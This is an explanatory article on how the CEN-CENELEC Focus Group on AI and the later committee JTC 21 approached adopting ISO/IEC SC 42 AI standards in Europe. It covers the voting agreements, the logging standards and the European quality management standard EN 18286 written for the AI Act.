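# The CEN-CENELEC Focus Group on AI and the European adoption of international AI standards from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42

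## The 2020 road map and the needs it called European

The CEN-CENELEC Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence was a temporary group of more than 80 experts that advised two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, on AI but wrote no standards itself. When it first met, in April 2019, the international bodies ISO and IEC had been working on AI standards for a year, and Europe had almost none of its own. In its road map of September 2020, the group recommended that Europe adopt international standards wherever they fit and write its own only where they don't. The principle is reasonable but hard to apply, because someone has to decide which needs the international standards leave unmet and which of those are specifically European.

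### Who writes standards, and when they count in law

A technical standard is a published agreement on how to name, build, test or manage something, and using one is normally voluntary. ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) write standards for the whole world. IEC covers electrical and electronic technology, and ISO covers nearly everything else. Their members are national standards bodies, one per country, such as DIN in Germany or ANSI in the United States. Computing falls under both organizations, so they run a joint committee for it, JTC 1. JTC 1 created an AI subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), which first met in Beijing in April 2018. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2020* (2020), 31 national bodies were participating members by September 2020 and 16 were observers. SC 42 had 21 active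 projects, 11 of them less than a year old.

Europe has the same division of labour, with CENELEC responsible for electrotechnical matters and CEN for the rest. Their members are again national standards bodies, from 34 countries, including some outside the EU, such as Britain. DIN can therefore vote on the same AI standard twice, once in SC 42 and once in Europe. A national body is free to ignore an ISO or IEC standard, but once CEN or CENELEC approves a European Standard, which has the letters EN in front of its number, every member must adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standard. CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022) describes the commercial attraction as "one single standard" in place of 34 conflicting ones.

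Some European Standards also carry legal weight. The AI Act, which the European Commission proposed on 21 April 2021, is one of the EU product laws that state requirements in general terms and leave the technical detail to standards. It does this for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring. For example, the law requires that people be able to oversee such a system, and a standard has to specify what a developer should build and check.

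The Commission first issues a standardisation request, a formal order for standards that support a law. CEN and CENELEC accept it, and their committee writes or adopts the standards, which are called harmonised standards. About a quarter of all European Standards are of this kind. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, a company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, meaning the authorities have to presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company can still show compliance some other way, but then it has to make the whole case itself. The Commission issued its request for the AI Act in May 2023. According to The European Files, the request covered ten aspects of AI systems. Six are properties of the system: accuracy, robustness, security against attack, transparency, record keeping and human oversight. The other four concern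 the work around it: managing risks, managing data, running a quality management system, and assessing conformity with the requirements.

None of that was in place when the Focus Group did its work, but its members knew that a law was probably coming and roughly what it would cover.

### What the Focus Group found

CEN and CENELEC set up the group in December 2018, though some accounts give 2019, the year it first met. *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the European Commission's rolling plan for standards in information technology, lists the group's tasks. The group was to map existing AI standardisation, identify specific needs, recommend how to handle AI ethics "in the European context", and monitor changes in EU law. It was also to encourage more Europeans to take part in ISO and IEC committees, so its mandate favoured international work from the start.

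The Commission's White Paper on AI of February 2020 was the closest thing to a law that the Focus Group had to work from. It proposed mandatory requirements for high-risk systems only, covering training data, record keeping, information about a system's performance, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight. The Commission received more than 1,200 responses, including one that the Focus Group sent in June 2020, three months before the road map.

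The group drew on Wolfgang Ziegler's survey *A Landscape Analysis of Standardisation in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) for its picture of existing work. The survey compared five organisations: ISO/IEC (counted as one), the engineers' association IEEE, the telecommunications bodies ITU-T and ETSI, and CEN-CENELEC. The first four had been active in AI for several years, while CEN-CENELEC had launched a focus group. The road map's count of active work items was 14 for ISO/IEC, 15 for IEEE and one for CEN-CENELEC.

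These numbers soon went out of date, as SC 42's total of 21 projects in the month of the road map shows. They also measure activity more than usefulness, because a count gives the same weight to requirements that an auditor can check and to a collection of examples. Much of what SC 42 had finished or nearly finished by September 2020 was of the second kind: documents on big data, an overview of trustworthiness, and a catalogue of more than 130 AI use cases. Nobody could show compliance with a law by following such a catalogue. Still, any plausible count would have shown that the work was going on elsewhere.

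Europeans were doing much of that work, though. The Focus Group found that Europeans held 18 leadership posts in AI standardisation, most of them in SC 42. Adopting SC 42's standards therefore meant adopting texts that Europeans had helped to shape. The number of posts is a limited measure of influence, however. SC 42's chair was American and ANSI supplied its committee manager, so the European posts were lower down. Someone who leads a working group or edits a draft can steer the text but cannot outvote the national bodies.

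### A committee to mirror SC 42

The Focus Group recommended that CEN and CENELEC create a joint committee for AI, which should "mirror, but not duplicate" SC 42. National standards bodies run mirror committees, which follow the work of an international or European committee and settle the national position on it. DIN and the German electrotechnical body DKE, for instance, have a joint committee that mirrors the European AI committee. The proposed European committee would similarly follow SC 42's programme, put suitable standards forward for adoption in Europe under existing cooperation agreements, and open its own projects only where it found a gap. Danish Standards, the Danish national body, teaches the same idea as "international first".

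The main reason for adopting international standards is a shortage of experts able to write them. Many of these experts already sat in SC 42, and a European Standard takes roughly three to five years to develop. In its later plan for the new committee, CEN-CENELEC justified mirroring ISO and IEC as a way to make the best use of European resources and expertise and to continue the technical cooperation. Duplicated work was a second concern. Patrick Bezombes, who co-chaired the Focus Group, told a cybersecurity conference in February 2021 that AI standardisation was fragmented and that overlaps were multiplying. Vocabulary was a particular danger, since committees that define the same terms differently produce standards that do not work together.

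The group meant European work to be the exception. In that talk, *AI and Cybersecurity*, Bezombes (2021) said that most SC 42 standards "will constitute the basis of EU standards". Bezombes listed safety, ethics and sovereignty as possible areas for European initiatives, and put a question mark after security.

### How Annex D sorted the needs

Annex D of the road map applies the principle to specific topics. It lists standardisation needs, and for each one the group recommended following SC 42, checking whether international work covers European needs, or starting European work. The table gives examples. Its last column, which is not from the annex, shows the nearest work that SC 42 had under way or had finished in September 2020.

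| Need | Recommendation | Nearest SC 42 work at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AI management system | Follow SC 42 | ISO/IEC 42001, begun within the past year |
| Robustness | Follow SC 42 | ISO/IEC 24029, on neural networks, in development |
| Data quality management | Follow SC 42 | ISO/IEC 5259 series, begun within the past year |
| Ontology of trustworthiness | Check coverage of European needs | ISO/IEC TR 24028, an overview of trustworthiness, published 2020 |
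| Description of ethical properties | Start European work | ISO/IEC 24368, an overview of ethical and societal concerns, in development |
| Ethical risk levels | Start European work | ISO/IEC 23894, on risk management, in draft |
| Data protection | Start European work | None of its own; it coordinates with SC 27, the security committee |
| Digital sovereignty | Start European work | None |

The first three rows look like the safe ones. A management system standard describes how an organisation should run its processes, and there is no obvious reason why a well-run AI company in Lyon should differ from one in Osaka. Robustness, meaning how well a system holds up when its inputs change, is a matter of engineering and mathematics. But the advice to follow SC 42 was partly advice to trust texts that did not exist yet. ISO/IEC 42001 and the 5259 series were new projects, and nobody in September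 2020 could compare them with the requirements of a law that nobody had written either. (For the management system, the AI Act would upset the recommendation.)

The middle outcome was the most cautious and, given how little anyone knew, probably the most sensible. An ontology of trustworthiness is a structured vocabulary that would specify which qualities the word includes and how they relate to each other. SC 42 had just published its overview of trustworthiness, and an expert group advising the Commission had drawn up its own list of seven requirements for trustworthy AI. If the two divide the subject differently, a law based on one will be hard to align with standards based on the other, and the only way to find out is to compare them.

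The meaning of "European" in the last four rows needs explaining, because international committees were already working on at least the ethical topics. SC 42 resolved at its first meeting to include societal concerns in its programme, after ISO's management board had commented on the plans for the committee, and it had a project on ethics under way. IEEE had a series of projects on ethical questions. The Focus Group therefore needed some other reason to say that Europe should start its own work on ethics.

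### Which reasons hold up

The road map's best argument is an analogy with radio emissions. Electronic devices give off radio waves that can disturb other devices. An international standard specifies how to measure these emissions, and each region then sets its own limit. Laboratories everywhere can use the same method, and two regions can set different limits without either being wrong about the physics.

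Applied to AI, the division might mean that SC 42 standardises how to measure the gap between a hiring system's error rates for men and for women, and Europe decides how large a gap is acceptable. The disagreement about values is then limited to one number, and everything else stays shared. Any supposed European need can be tested by asking whether it is a limit or a way of measuring.

The test supports only part of the sorting in Annex D. Ethical risk levels pass, since a level is a kind of limit. A standard way of describing a system's ethical properties looks much more like a measuring method, so by the analogy it should have gone to SC 42. Data protection passes in part. The EU's own data protection law, the GDPR, sets what a company may do with personal data, but techniques for protecting the data work the same way everywhere.

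The analogy also assumes that a measuring method exists, as it does for radio emissions. For fairness and ethics, Bezombes still listed "How to specify and assess?" as an open issue five months after the road map. A region that wants to set a limit on something nobody can yet measure has to work on the method as well as the threshold. That may be a better justification for the ethics rows, but it weakens as soon as SC 42 produces a method.

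Two other examples in the road map are less convincing as European needs. One is bias in translation. Finnish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so a system translating from Finnish into English must choose between them, and it may choose "he" for a doctor and "she" for a nurse. Europe has good reason to care about this because it has many languages, but the same problem arises in translating from Turkish, Persian or Bengali, whose pronouns also don't distinguish "he" from "she". A test for translation bias would be useful everywhere, and the languages in the test set could vary with the user.

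The other example is databases of speed limits, which a car with driver assistance might rely on. Speed limits vary from country to country within Europe, and Britain posts them in miles per hour while its neighbours use kilometres, so the local differences are real but do not set Europe apart from the rest of the world. The format of such a database could be international and the contents would have to be national, so it is hard to see what a European standard would add. Both examples show that data from one place can fail in another. That is a reason for an international standard to require local data, but it has little bearing on who should write the standard.

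Digital sovereignty, roughly Europe's ability to control the digital technology it depends on, differs from the other needs. Annex D listed it among the subjects for European work, but the group reached no consensus on the risks to sovereignty, which made it hard to specify a standard against them. Bezombes acknowledged this difficulty in a February 2021 talk, which gave the first need as to "better understand" digital sovereignty. The candidate subjects in the talk were very broad and included digital identity, ownership, jurisdiction and territory. Bezombes gave one argument for treating the matter at European level, which was to avoid national bias. That is a reason to avoid 34 separate national answers, but it does not establish what the European answer should contain.

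By March 2022 the official list of reasons had changed. The plan CEN-CENELEC drew up that month names several "European specificities" that could justify a European standard, including the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, the proposed AI Act and the need to fit with existing law such as the GDPR. These are much firmer reasons than translation bias, because a legal text states what the standard has to support, and SC 42 has no duty to support EU law. They also fit the radio analogy fairly well, with the law setting the limit that the region sets for radio.

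The same list includes the timetable of the AI regulation, which is unrelated to values or content. The draft law implied that standards would be finished by the end of 2024, and an international committee could write the right standard but deliver it too late. The European committee was late too. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gives a target of the fourth quarter of 2026. The plan also allows for a "very pro-active" agenda in some cases because of Europe's ambition to lead in AI. That reason could justify a European project on any subject, so it doesn't help distinguish European needs from others.

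In another edition of its rolling plan, the European Commission gave natural language processing and AI-enhanced nudging (the use of AI to steer people's choices) as examples of "home-grown" European projects. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, listed both subjects among the SC 42 standards under development. This can be read as Europeans successfully exporting their concerns, but it also suggests that the needs were never especially European and that Europeans had noticed them earlier than others.

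### The founding of JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC quickly followed the Focus Group's main recommendation. On 3 March 2021 they announced a joint technical committee for AI, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, with Danish Standards as its secretariat. It began work on 1 June. The Focus Group disbanded and handed over its documents, and Bezombes became vice-chair of the new committee. The announcement, CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC launched a new Joint TC on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), cites the response to the White Paper and a German road map for AI standards as the basis for the committee. CEN-CENELEC's general page on AI, *Artificial Intelligence*, adds the Focus Group's own road map. There is little doubt that the committee grew out of the Focus Group's work, since CEN-CENELEC's *European Standards support the EU ambitions on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), published on the day the Commission proposed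 the AI Act, gave the committee the job of implementing the road map's recommendations.

JTC 21's first choices for adoption followed the road map closely. It picked two of SC 42's most basic documents: ISO/IEC 22989, on AI concepts and terminology, and ISO/IEC 23053, a framework for describing systems that use machine learning. A shared vocabulary was a natural first step if the worry was that committees would misunderstand each other.

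The formal scope of JTC 21 commits it less firmly to adopting international standards than the March announcement did. In the announcement, CEN-CENELEC promised that JTC 21 "will proceed with the identification and adoption" of international standards from bodies such as SC 42. Under the scope, as DIN reproduces it, JTC 21 "shall also consider the adoption of relevant international standards", again with SC 42 as the example. The scope contains no presumption in favour of the international text and does not require JTC 21 to give reasons for turning one down. The wording on European work is stronger, since the committee "shall produce" standards that address European market and societal needs and that underpin "primarily EU legislation, policies, principles, and values". The Focus Group had made European standards the exception, and the scope allows JTC 21 to keep them so but does not require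 it.

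## How an international standard becomes a European one: the Vienna and Frankfurt agreements

JTC 21 already had a way to adopt SC 42's standards. ISO and CEN signed the Vienna Agreement on technical cooperation in 1991 and revised it in 2001. IEC and CENELEC made the Lugano Agreement in 1991, revised it in Dresden in 1996, and signed the current version, the Frankfurt Agreement, in October 2016. The Vienna and Frankfurt agreements commit the members to work primarily at international level, so the Focus Group's advice on AI was already the general policy in other fields.

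In practice, the policy has produced a minority of CEN's standards. According to CEN and ISO's *Introduction to the Vienna Agreement and the different cooperation modalities* (2026), 35% are identical to ISO standards and 65% are purely European. Only 0.17% are modified versions of ISO standards, so CEN almost always adopts an ISO standard unchanged or writes its own.

### Who leads and how the votes run

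Under the Vienna Agreement, an ISO committee and a CEN committee can agree to develop a standard together. Each opens a project, and one leads the drafting, ISO by default. CEN may lead only if it can justify doing so and a simple majority of the ISO committee's participating members from outside CEN agree. The committee that isn't leading sees early drafts, can comment, and may send up to four observers to meetings.

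The Frankfurt Agreement doesn't require such a decision for each project. Every IEC draft that goes to a vote automatically goes to a vote in CENELEC too, unless CENELEC has exempted the subject. The agreement (CENELEC, 2016) also requires CENELEC to offer its own new projects to IEC unless they don't suit European needs. CENELEC may finish the work itself if IEC falls behind the agreed plan.

A jointly developed text goes through two rounds of voting, each held on both sides at once. At the enquiry stage national bodies have 12 weeks to vote and comment, after several weeks for translation, and the leading committee deals with comments from both sides. The final draft then goes to an eight-week vote, after which only editorial corrections are normally possible. The two sides count the votes differently:

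| Organisation | What a draft needs to pass |
|---|---|
| ISO | 75% of the national bodies casting a vote |
| CEN | 55% of the votes cast, from countries with 65% of the population of all countries voting |
| CENELEC | A simple majority of the votes cast, and 71% of the weighted votes |

The ISO figure comes from ISO (2026) and the European ones from CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026). Abstentions don't count in European votes. JTC 21 belongs to both European organisations, but the rules assign each of its projects to one of them, which was CEN for the AI standards discussed below.

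A change in EU law in 2022 led CEN and CENELEC to count votes twice on standards that the Commission has requested, once for all members and once for "Blue-type" members, essentially the national bodies of the EU and the wider European Economic Area. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy*, a standard passes if the Blue-type members approve it, even if the full membership rejects it. If the Blue-type members reject it and the full membership approves it, the committee and the technical boards look for a compromise, and if they find none, the Blue-type members decide. Britain and Türkiye still vote on standards for the AI Act, but they can't get one adopted if the Blue-type members oppose it.

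IEC and CENELEC can also disagree. If IEC approves a text and CENELEC rejects it, IEC publishes it anyway. CENELEC then either does without a European version or drafts changes, known as common modifications, that would make the text acceptable. If CENELEC approves a text and IEC rejects it, CENELEC can drop it or publish it as a purely European standard. The Frankfurt Agreement acknowledges that a country might reasonably vote yes in one body and no in the other, because only the European Standard would bind it. The Vienna Agreement likewise lets ISO and CEN proceed separately if joint work fails.

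### Which agreement covers SC 42

SC 42's standards belong to ISO and IEC jointly, so in principle both agreements apply. But according to CENELEC's guidance page *European Standards (EN IEC)*, dated November 2018, standards from JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee, are permanently exempt from the automatic parallel procedure, so CENELEC adopts one only when its technical board decides to.

The exemption removes the automatic vote but still allows a deliberate parallel project. ISO/IEC 24970, the logging standard described below, went through as a draft on both sides. Ordinary IEC standards become European by default unless someone objects, but an SC 42 standard has to be proposed first. The Focus Group's "international first" strategy for AI therefore depends on JTC 21 choosing to act on it each time.

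Adopting a finished standard is fairly simple. The European committee proposes a project, the members vote on the unchanged text at enquiry, and if they approve it, no final vote is needed. CEN also waives its usual requirement that five members commit to taking part. Adoption can still be slow. SC 42's management system standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023, and CEN approved it as EN ISO/IEC 42001 on 13 March 2026. An enquiry takes 12 weeks, so most of the delay must have come before the vote.

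### What national bodies must then do

Once CEN approves a standard, its members normally have six months to give it the status of a national standard. They can publish the identical text or announce that they endorse it. They may translate it but not alter it or pick among its options. The European edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) gives September 2026 as the deadline for adopting EN ISO/IEC 42001 and withdrawing conflicting national standards. Slovenia's national body published its version in May. The duty covers all 34 countries, except that when a standard passes only on the Blue-type count, the other members have to implement it only if they voted for it.

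An earlier restriction on national bodies is the standstill rule. From the day CEN or CENELEC opens a project, their members may not publish a new national standard that would undermine it. They may still adopt a published ISO or IEC standard unchanged if no European Standard exists yet. A country could therefore adopt ISO/IEC 42001 in 2024 without waiting for JTC 21, which may be one reason European adoption was not urgent.

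Adoption also has a long-term drawback. Once CEN and CENELEC have adopted an ISO or IEC standard, they rely on the international periodic review instead of running their own. This saves experts' time, but it means SC 42 largely sets the timetable for updating the European text.

### Four ways to use an international standard, and what each is worth in law

These duties on national bodies give companies no legal protection under the AI Act. For a presumption of conformity, the Commission must still have requested the standard and cited it in the Official Journal. Citation confirms that the Commission considers the text to do what it is meant to do. The standards specialist Adam Leon Smith writes in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that this step is needed because the European organisations could in theory adopt a standard that was "gibberish,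 blank, or plain wrong".

European work can use an international standard in four main ways.

| Route | What Europe publishes | Legal effect under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Identical adoption | The same text with a European cover and foreword | None without a Commission request and a citation |
| Adoption with European changes or annexes | The text with modifications, or with an annex linking its clauses to the law | The same; the annex shows which legal requirements a citation could cover |
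| Normative reference | A European standard that makes the international one indispensable | The international text counts as far as the European standard requires it, once the Official Journal cites the European standard |
| Informative mapping table | A European standard with a table showing where the two overlap | None for the international text |

EN ISO/IEC 42001 is an example of identical adoption. CEN approved it "without any modification", and the European additions contain no annex connecting it to the AI Act. A company certified to it may have good processes, but the authorities don't have to presume that the company complies with the Act.

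For adoption with changes, CEN and CENELEC have different habits. CENELEC treats common modifications as a normal tool and offers them to IEC for the next revision of the international standard. CEN prefers to reopen the text jointly with ISO. If that isn't possible, it can publish a modified version, but it has to explain the changes and use a different number. An annex is a lighter addition because it leaves the shared text alone. (The labels are confusing: in CEN, Annex ZA links a standard to EU law, while in CENELEC Annex ZA lists equivalent standards and Annex ZZ covers the law.)

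A normative reference is the strongest route that avoids adopting a legal annex for the international text itself. Smith quotes the Blue Guide, the Commission's guide to EU product rules, for the principle that complying with the referenced standard counts as a way to meet the requirement that cites it. This applies only to what is referenced, so if a European standard requires one chapter of an ISO text, following the other chapters does not count towards meeting the requirement.

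A mapping table only helps a company reuse work it has already done. EN 18286, on quality management, uses mapping tables for the international standards it mentions, which leaves companies free to meet its requirements by other means. A company that makes its own case for compliance may also rely on any standard it likes, even an internal one.

### The example of logging

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically while they operate. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an explanation from the German electrotechnical association, lists three purposes for these logs: spotting risks or major changes to the system, letting the provider monitor it after sale, and letting the organisation that uses it monitor its operation. Logs from systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, must also show when each use began and ended, which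 database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who checked the result.

Two draft standards cover event logging in AI systems. One of them, ISO/IEC 24970, comes from SC 42 and applies to any AI system. It describes what should trigger a log entry (ordinary operation, automated monitoring or human intervention), what the entry should contain, and who may read or delete it, but does not impose a fixed data format. CEN-CENELEC gave its side of the project to JTC 21's working group on engineering. The draft therefore had two names, ISO/IEC DIS 24970 internationally and prEN ISO/IEC 24970 in Europe.

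The other draft, prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework*, is JTC 21's own. It takes its definitions of "AI system", "provider" and "deployer" from the AI Act. A provider must use the hazards the system presents to determine which events to log, and a separate clause covers biometric identification. The hazards also affect record keeping. If a possible harm is irreversible, for instance, the provider must keep logs long enough to identify the harm and trace its cause. Annex ZA matches the clauses to the Act.

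Clause 2 of prEN 18229-1 lists the European version of ISO/IEC 24970 as a normative reference. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, would use prEN 18229-1 to decide what to record and for how long, and ISO/IEC 24970 for much of the detail of how to record it. Once the Official Journal cited the finished version of prEN 18229-1, following it, including whatever it requires from ISO/IEC 24970, would give the company a presumption of conformity with the parts of Article 12 it covers. Following ISO/IEC 24970 alone would not give the company that presumption unless the Official Journal cited that standard too.

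In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) presents this as the Vienna Agreement working as intended, with the technical content developed internationally and the legal connection made in Europe. The division is sensible, but CEN and ISO call identical standards the "highest goal", so a complete success would have been one shared text with a European legal annex. JTC 21 needed a second document because Article 12 has requirements, such as the biometric records, that go well beyond a general account of logging.

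Neither document had legal effect by the middle of 2026. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025) records that the international enquiry vote on 24970 ran from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026. By 5 June the text had become a final draft. prEN 18229-1 went out for enquiry on 28 May. Those are the latest dated milestones for the two drafts as of December 2026. An enquiry lasts 12 weeks, or 16 with an extension, so the one on prEN 18229-1 should have closed by late September. CEN forecasts publication on 30 May 2027, so a company preparing for Article 12 in December 2026 should not count on a presumption of conformity from either text.

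### How much of SC 42's work Europe has adopted

By December 2026 Europe had adopted at least six SC 42 documents. Five of them appear, by their scope, in CEN-CENELEC's catalogue for the committee, *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, and the sixth is the management system standard.

| SC 42 document | Subject | European form |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance on risk management | European Standard |
| ISO/IEC 8183 | Data life cycle | European Standard |
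| ISO/IEC 25059 | Quality model for AI systems | European Standard |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management system | European Standard, March 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Treatment of unwanted bias | Technical specification |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Robustness of neural networks | Technical report |

The total is a minimum because it counts only documents with a confirmed European edition. It leaves out ISO/IEC 22989 on terminology and ISO/IEC 23053 on machine learning, which were JTC 21's first choices for adoption, and the 5259 series on data quality. ISO/IEC 12792, a taxonomy of the information that makes an AI system transparent, is a borderline case because the catalogue lists it as a draft, while Smith already calls it EN ISO/IEC 12792.

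The documents in the last two rows carry less weight than the others. Countries do not have to withdraw national standards that conflict with a technical specification, and a technical report contains only information. The Focus Group told Europe to follow SC 42 on robustness, among other subjects, but the adopted report only describes existing ways of assessing robustness. Even the risk management standard is guidance, so it would be hard to use for testing whether a company has met a legal requirement. SC 42 has given Europe a good deal of shared vocabulary and method, but much less that an auditor could use to check compliance with the AI Act.

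### Where the procedure breaks down

The most basic difficulty is that an international standard has to work in countries where EU law does not apply. Under the Vienna Agreement, both sides work on a draft that includes the legal annex, which is removed from the ISO edition at publication and appears only in the European one. But the annex can only point to requirements in the main text, so it cannot add something the AI Act demands if the shared text leaves it out. The gap can be large. For example, the definition of harm in prEN 18229-1 includes interference with fundamental rights under EU law and refers to the EU's Charter. A committee with American, Chinese and Japanese members has little reason to write that into a global standard.

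Consultants working for the Commission check drafts of harmonised standards against the law. If they find that a final draft falls short, the vote stops for up to 12 weeks while the ISO and CEN committees decide what to do. CEN and ISO recommend revising the draft and having it assessed again. The committees can also remove the links to EU law, which keeps the shared standard but gives up its legal use. If they instead separate the two texts and continue independently, they lose the shared standard but can preserve the European text's legal use. They can also abandon the project or, in exceptional cases, go ahead without a new assessment.

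EU law makes it harder to adopt international standards as harmonised standards, but does not rule it out. Of the harmonised standards that CEN had offered for citation by the end of March 2026, 28.5% were identical to ISO standards or based on them, compared with 35% of CEN's standards as a whole. For AI, the difficulty depends on how far the Act departs from what SC 42 was willing to write.

Votes from outside Europe add a second constraint. ISO's 75% threshold means that if 31 national bodies vote, eight can block a draft. To get a text through, European experts may therefore have to give up wording that the Act needs. Countries outside Europe also have a grievance, because CEN's 34 members can vote in ISO too and may arrive with a position already settled. An earlier edition of CEN and ISO's *Vienna Agreement Guidelines* conceded that in some committees the arrangement "has not been a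 positive experience", and stressed the rights of all ISO members. CEN now promises to respond properly to comments from ISO members outside Europe, and can't take the lead without their consent. These protections are reasonable, but they make it harder for Europe to use an ISO project to meet its own legal needs.

Referring to unfinished standards can also cause delays. prEN 18229-1 reached enquiry more than 15 months after its due date of February 2025. All three standards it listed as normative references were still drafts at that point, so a delay to any of them could hold it up or force a change. Europe can't shorten ISO's procedure, but in October 2025 CEN-CENELEC agreed on an exceptional shortcut in its own procedure for AI standards. A draft that passes its enquiry can skip the final vote, and the comments are left for the next edition.

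Updates create a further problem for normative references. A dated reference fixes one edition, so the European standard keeps requiring the old text after SC 42 revises it. An undated reference means the latest edition, which would let SC 42 change what a company has to do to gain a presumption of conformity under EU law. A dated reference is safer for a legal text, but JTC 21 then has to revise its own standard whenever it wants to adopt a newer edition.

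## Where the AI Act required something different: quality management and risk

The road map advised Europe to follow SC 42's work on an AI management system standard and to consider adopting the finished standard. It also warned that a management system standard sets no requirements for products. That warning mattered more than the advice because the AI Act is a product law. Europe adopted SC 42's finished standard, ISO/IEC 42001, but the standard has no legal effect under the Act. The quality management standard with legal standing is EN 18286, which JTC 21 wrote itself.

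### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit

Doubts about ISO/IEC 42001 arose before SC 42 had finished it. In January 2023 JTC 21 proposed a work plan for supporting the Act, after surveying what other bodies, chiefly SC 42, had published or begun. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's research service, compared the plan with the Act's requirements and published its analysis that May. Werry, Ridgway and colleagues report in *EU Standardization Supporting the Artificial Intelligence Act* that international standards met the requirements in part, and that the European standards JTC 21 planned would fill many of the gaps. ISO/IEC 42001 had little on logging and record keeping, and treated both as optional. Both the standard and the Act were still drafts, so either could still have changed to fit the other better.

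SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, indicated the following May that the standard was not fully aligned with the final legal text. Smith edited the European replacement and so isn't a neutral source, but JTC 21's internal dashboard from August 2024 supports this account. The dashboard, reprinted in the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), marks ISO/IEC 42001 as "Will not be harmonised by the EC" and leaves open whether Europe still needs to adopt the standard.

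The JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (October 2024) gives the fullest explanation. Based on the final law and the standardisation request, it describes what a harmonised standard should contain on each of the ten aspects the Commission had asked for, and notes where ISO/IEC work fell short. The brief is not a clause-by-clause audit or the Commission's official position. But JTC 21 had good reason to take the Commission's researchers seriously, because the Commission decides which standards the Official Journal cites.

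The JRC objected mainly that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. These standards also focus more on how an organisation works than on the product it sells. Many contain only guidance, which can't support a presumption of conformity. The JRC wrote that ISO/IEC 42001 in particular was "not aligned in objectives and approach" with the Act, though some of its clauses were relevant and a European standard could refer to them.

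The JRC objected to ISO/IEC 42001 because of that standard's purpose, but it was open to using other international work. It thought SC 42's transparency taxonomy could be a solid foundation if the final version covered risks to individuals and society, and it saw a use for ISO's general tools for conformity assessment.

### From proposal to legal effect

By September 2024 JTC 21 had approved a project for a European quality management standard, which became EN 18286. The project responds to the Commission's request of May 2023 (M/593), which the Commission revised in 2025 to fit the final law (M/613).

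CEN and CENELEC held a public enquiry on the draft from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. The final vote closed on 11 June, and in July CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* announced that the standard had been published and was the first to support the AI Act. The project took less than two years, which is quick for a European Standard.

The last step was citation in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records that Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 appeared there and that the standard took effect on 14 October 2026. The Commission announced the citation five days later, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

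The scope of the presumption of conformity is less clear than the citation suggests. In the revised request, the European Commission describes a presumption for Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which contain the requirements for high-risk systems themselves, but the duty to run a quality management system is in Article 17. JTC 21 designed the standard to confer a presumption for Article 17, and Smith wrote before publication that it would "hopefully" do so.

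### How the two standards differ

BSI, the British national standards body, compared the two standards in a July 2026 webinar for companies (slides by Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026, *EN 18286*). BSI sells certification and training, so it has an interest in companies wanting both, but the main differences also appear in the enquiry draft.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Responsible governance of AI within an organisation | Compliance of a provider's AI systems with the Act |
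| Scope | The organisation and its management system | A defined set of AI systems, from inception to retirement |
| Meaning of "quality" | Not a quality standard; in ISO's general vocabulary, the degree to which something fulfils requirements, including customers' | Fulfilment of regulatory requirements |
| Choice of controls | The organisation selects from a list | The provider can't leave out a legal requirement, but can choose how to meet it |
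| Articles of the Act | None formally | Article 17, including the monitoring and incident reporting it refers to in Articles 72 and 73 |

The definition of quality is the oddest of these. JTC 21 started from ISO's wording, removed "degree of" and "inherent", and added "regulatory". In ordinary quality management, quality is a matter of degree and depends partly on what customers want. In the enquiry draft, it means compliance with the Act. Recruitment software that employers like because it fills vacancies quickly could score well under ISO's definition, but it would fail the draft's if it unlawfully marked down older applicants.

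The freedom to choose controls, which are measures such as keeping logs or checking where data came from, mattered more for the decision to write a new standard. ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation decide which controls on its list to apply, which makes sense for a standard meant to suit different kinds of organisations in different countries. But the Act requires every high-risk system to keep logs, so a company could follow the standard without meeting a legal requirement. Smith says a harmonised standard may not let the provider, the Act's term for the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, make arbitrary decisions of this kind.

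Under CEN-CENELEC's enquiry draft of EN 18286, a provider can meet each legal requirement by following a harmonised standard, a common specification adopted by the Commission, some other standard, or a technical solution of its own. The draft gives the example of a maker of AI fall detectors that develops a solution in-house from a detailed risk assessment. The provider has to document its strategy whichever option it chooses.

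To adapt ISO/IEC 42001, Europe would have had to change what is managed from the organisation to a set of systems, redefine the goal, and make optional controls compulsory. Little of the original would have kept its meaning. JTC 21 did not take up the JRC's suggestion in its strongest form, since the enquiry draft has no normative references, only the mapping tables and some notes for companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001.

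The draft still takes much of its vocabulary from international work. Most of its management terms come from the template ISO uses for all its management system standards, and five of its eight terms about AI systems come from SC 42's terminology standard.

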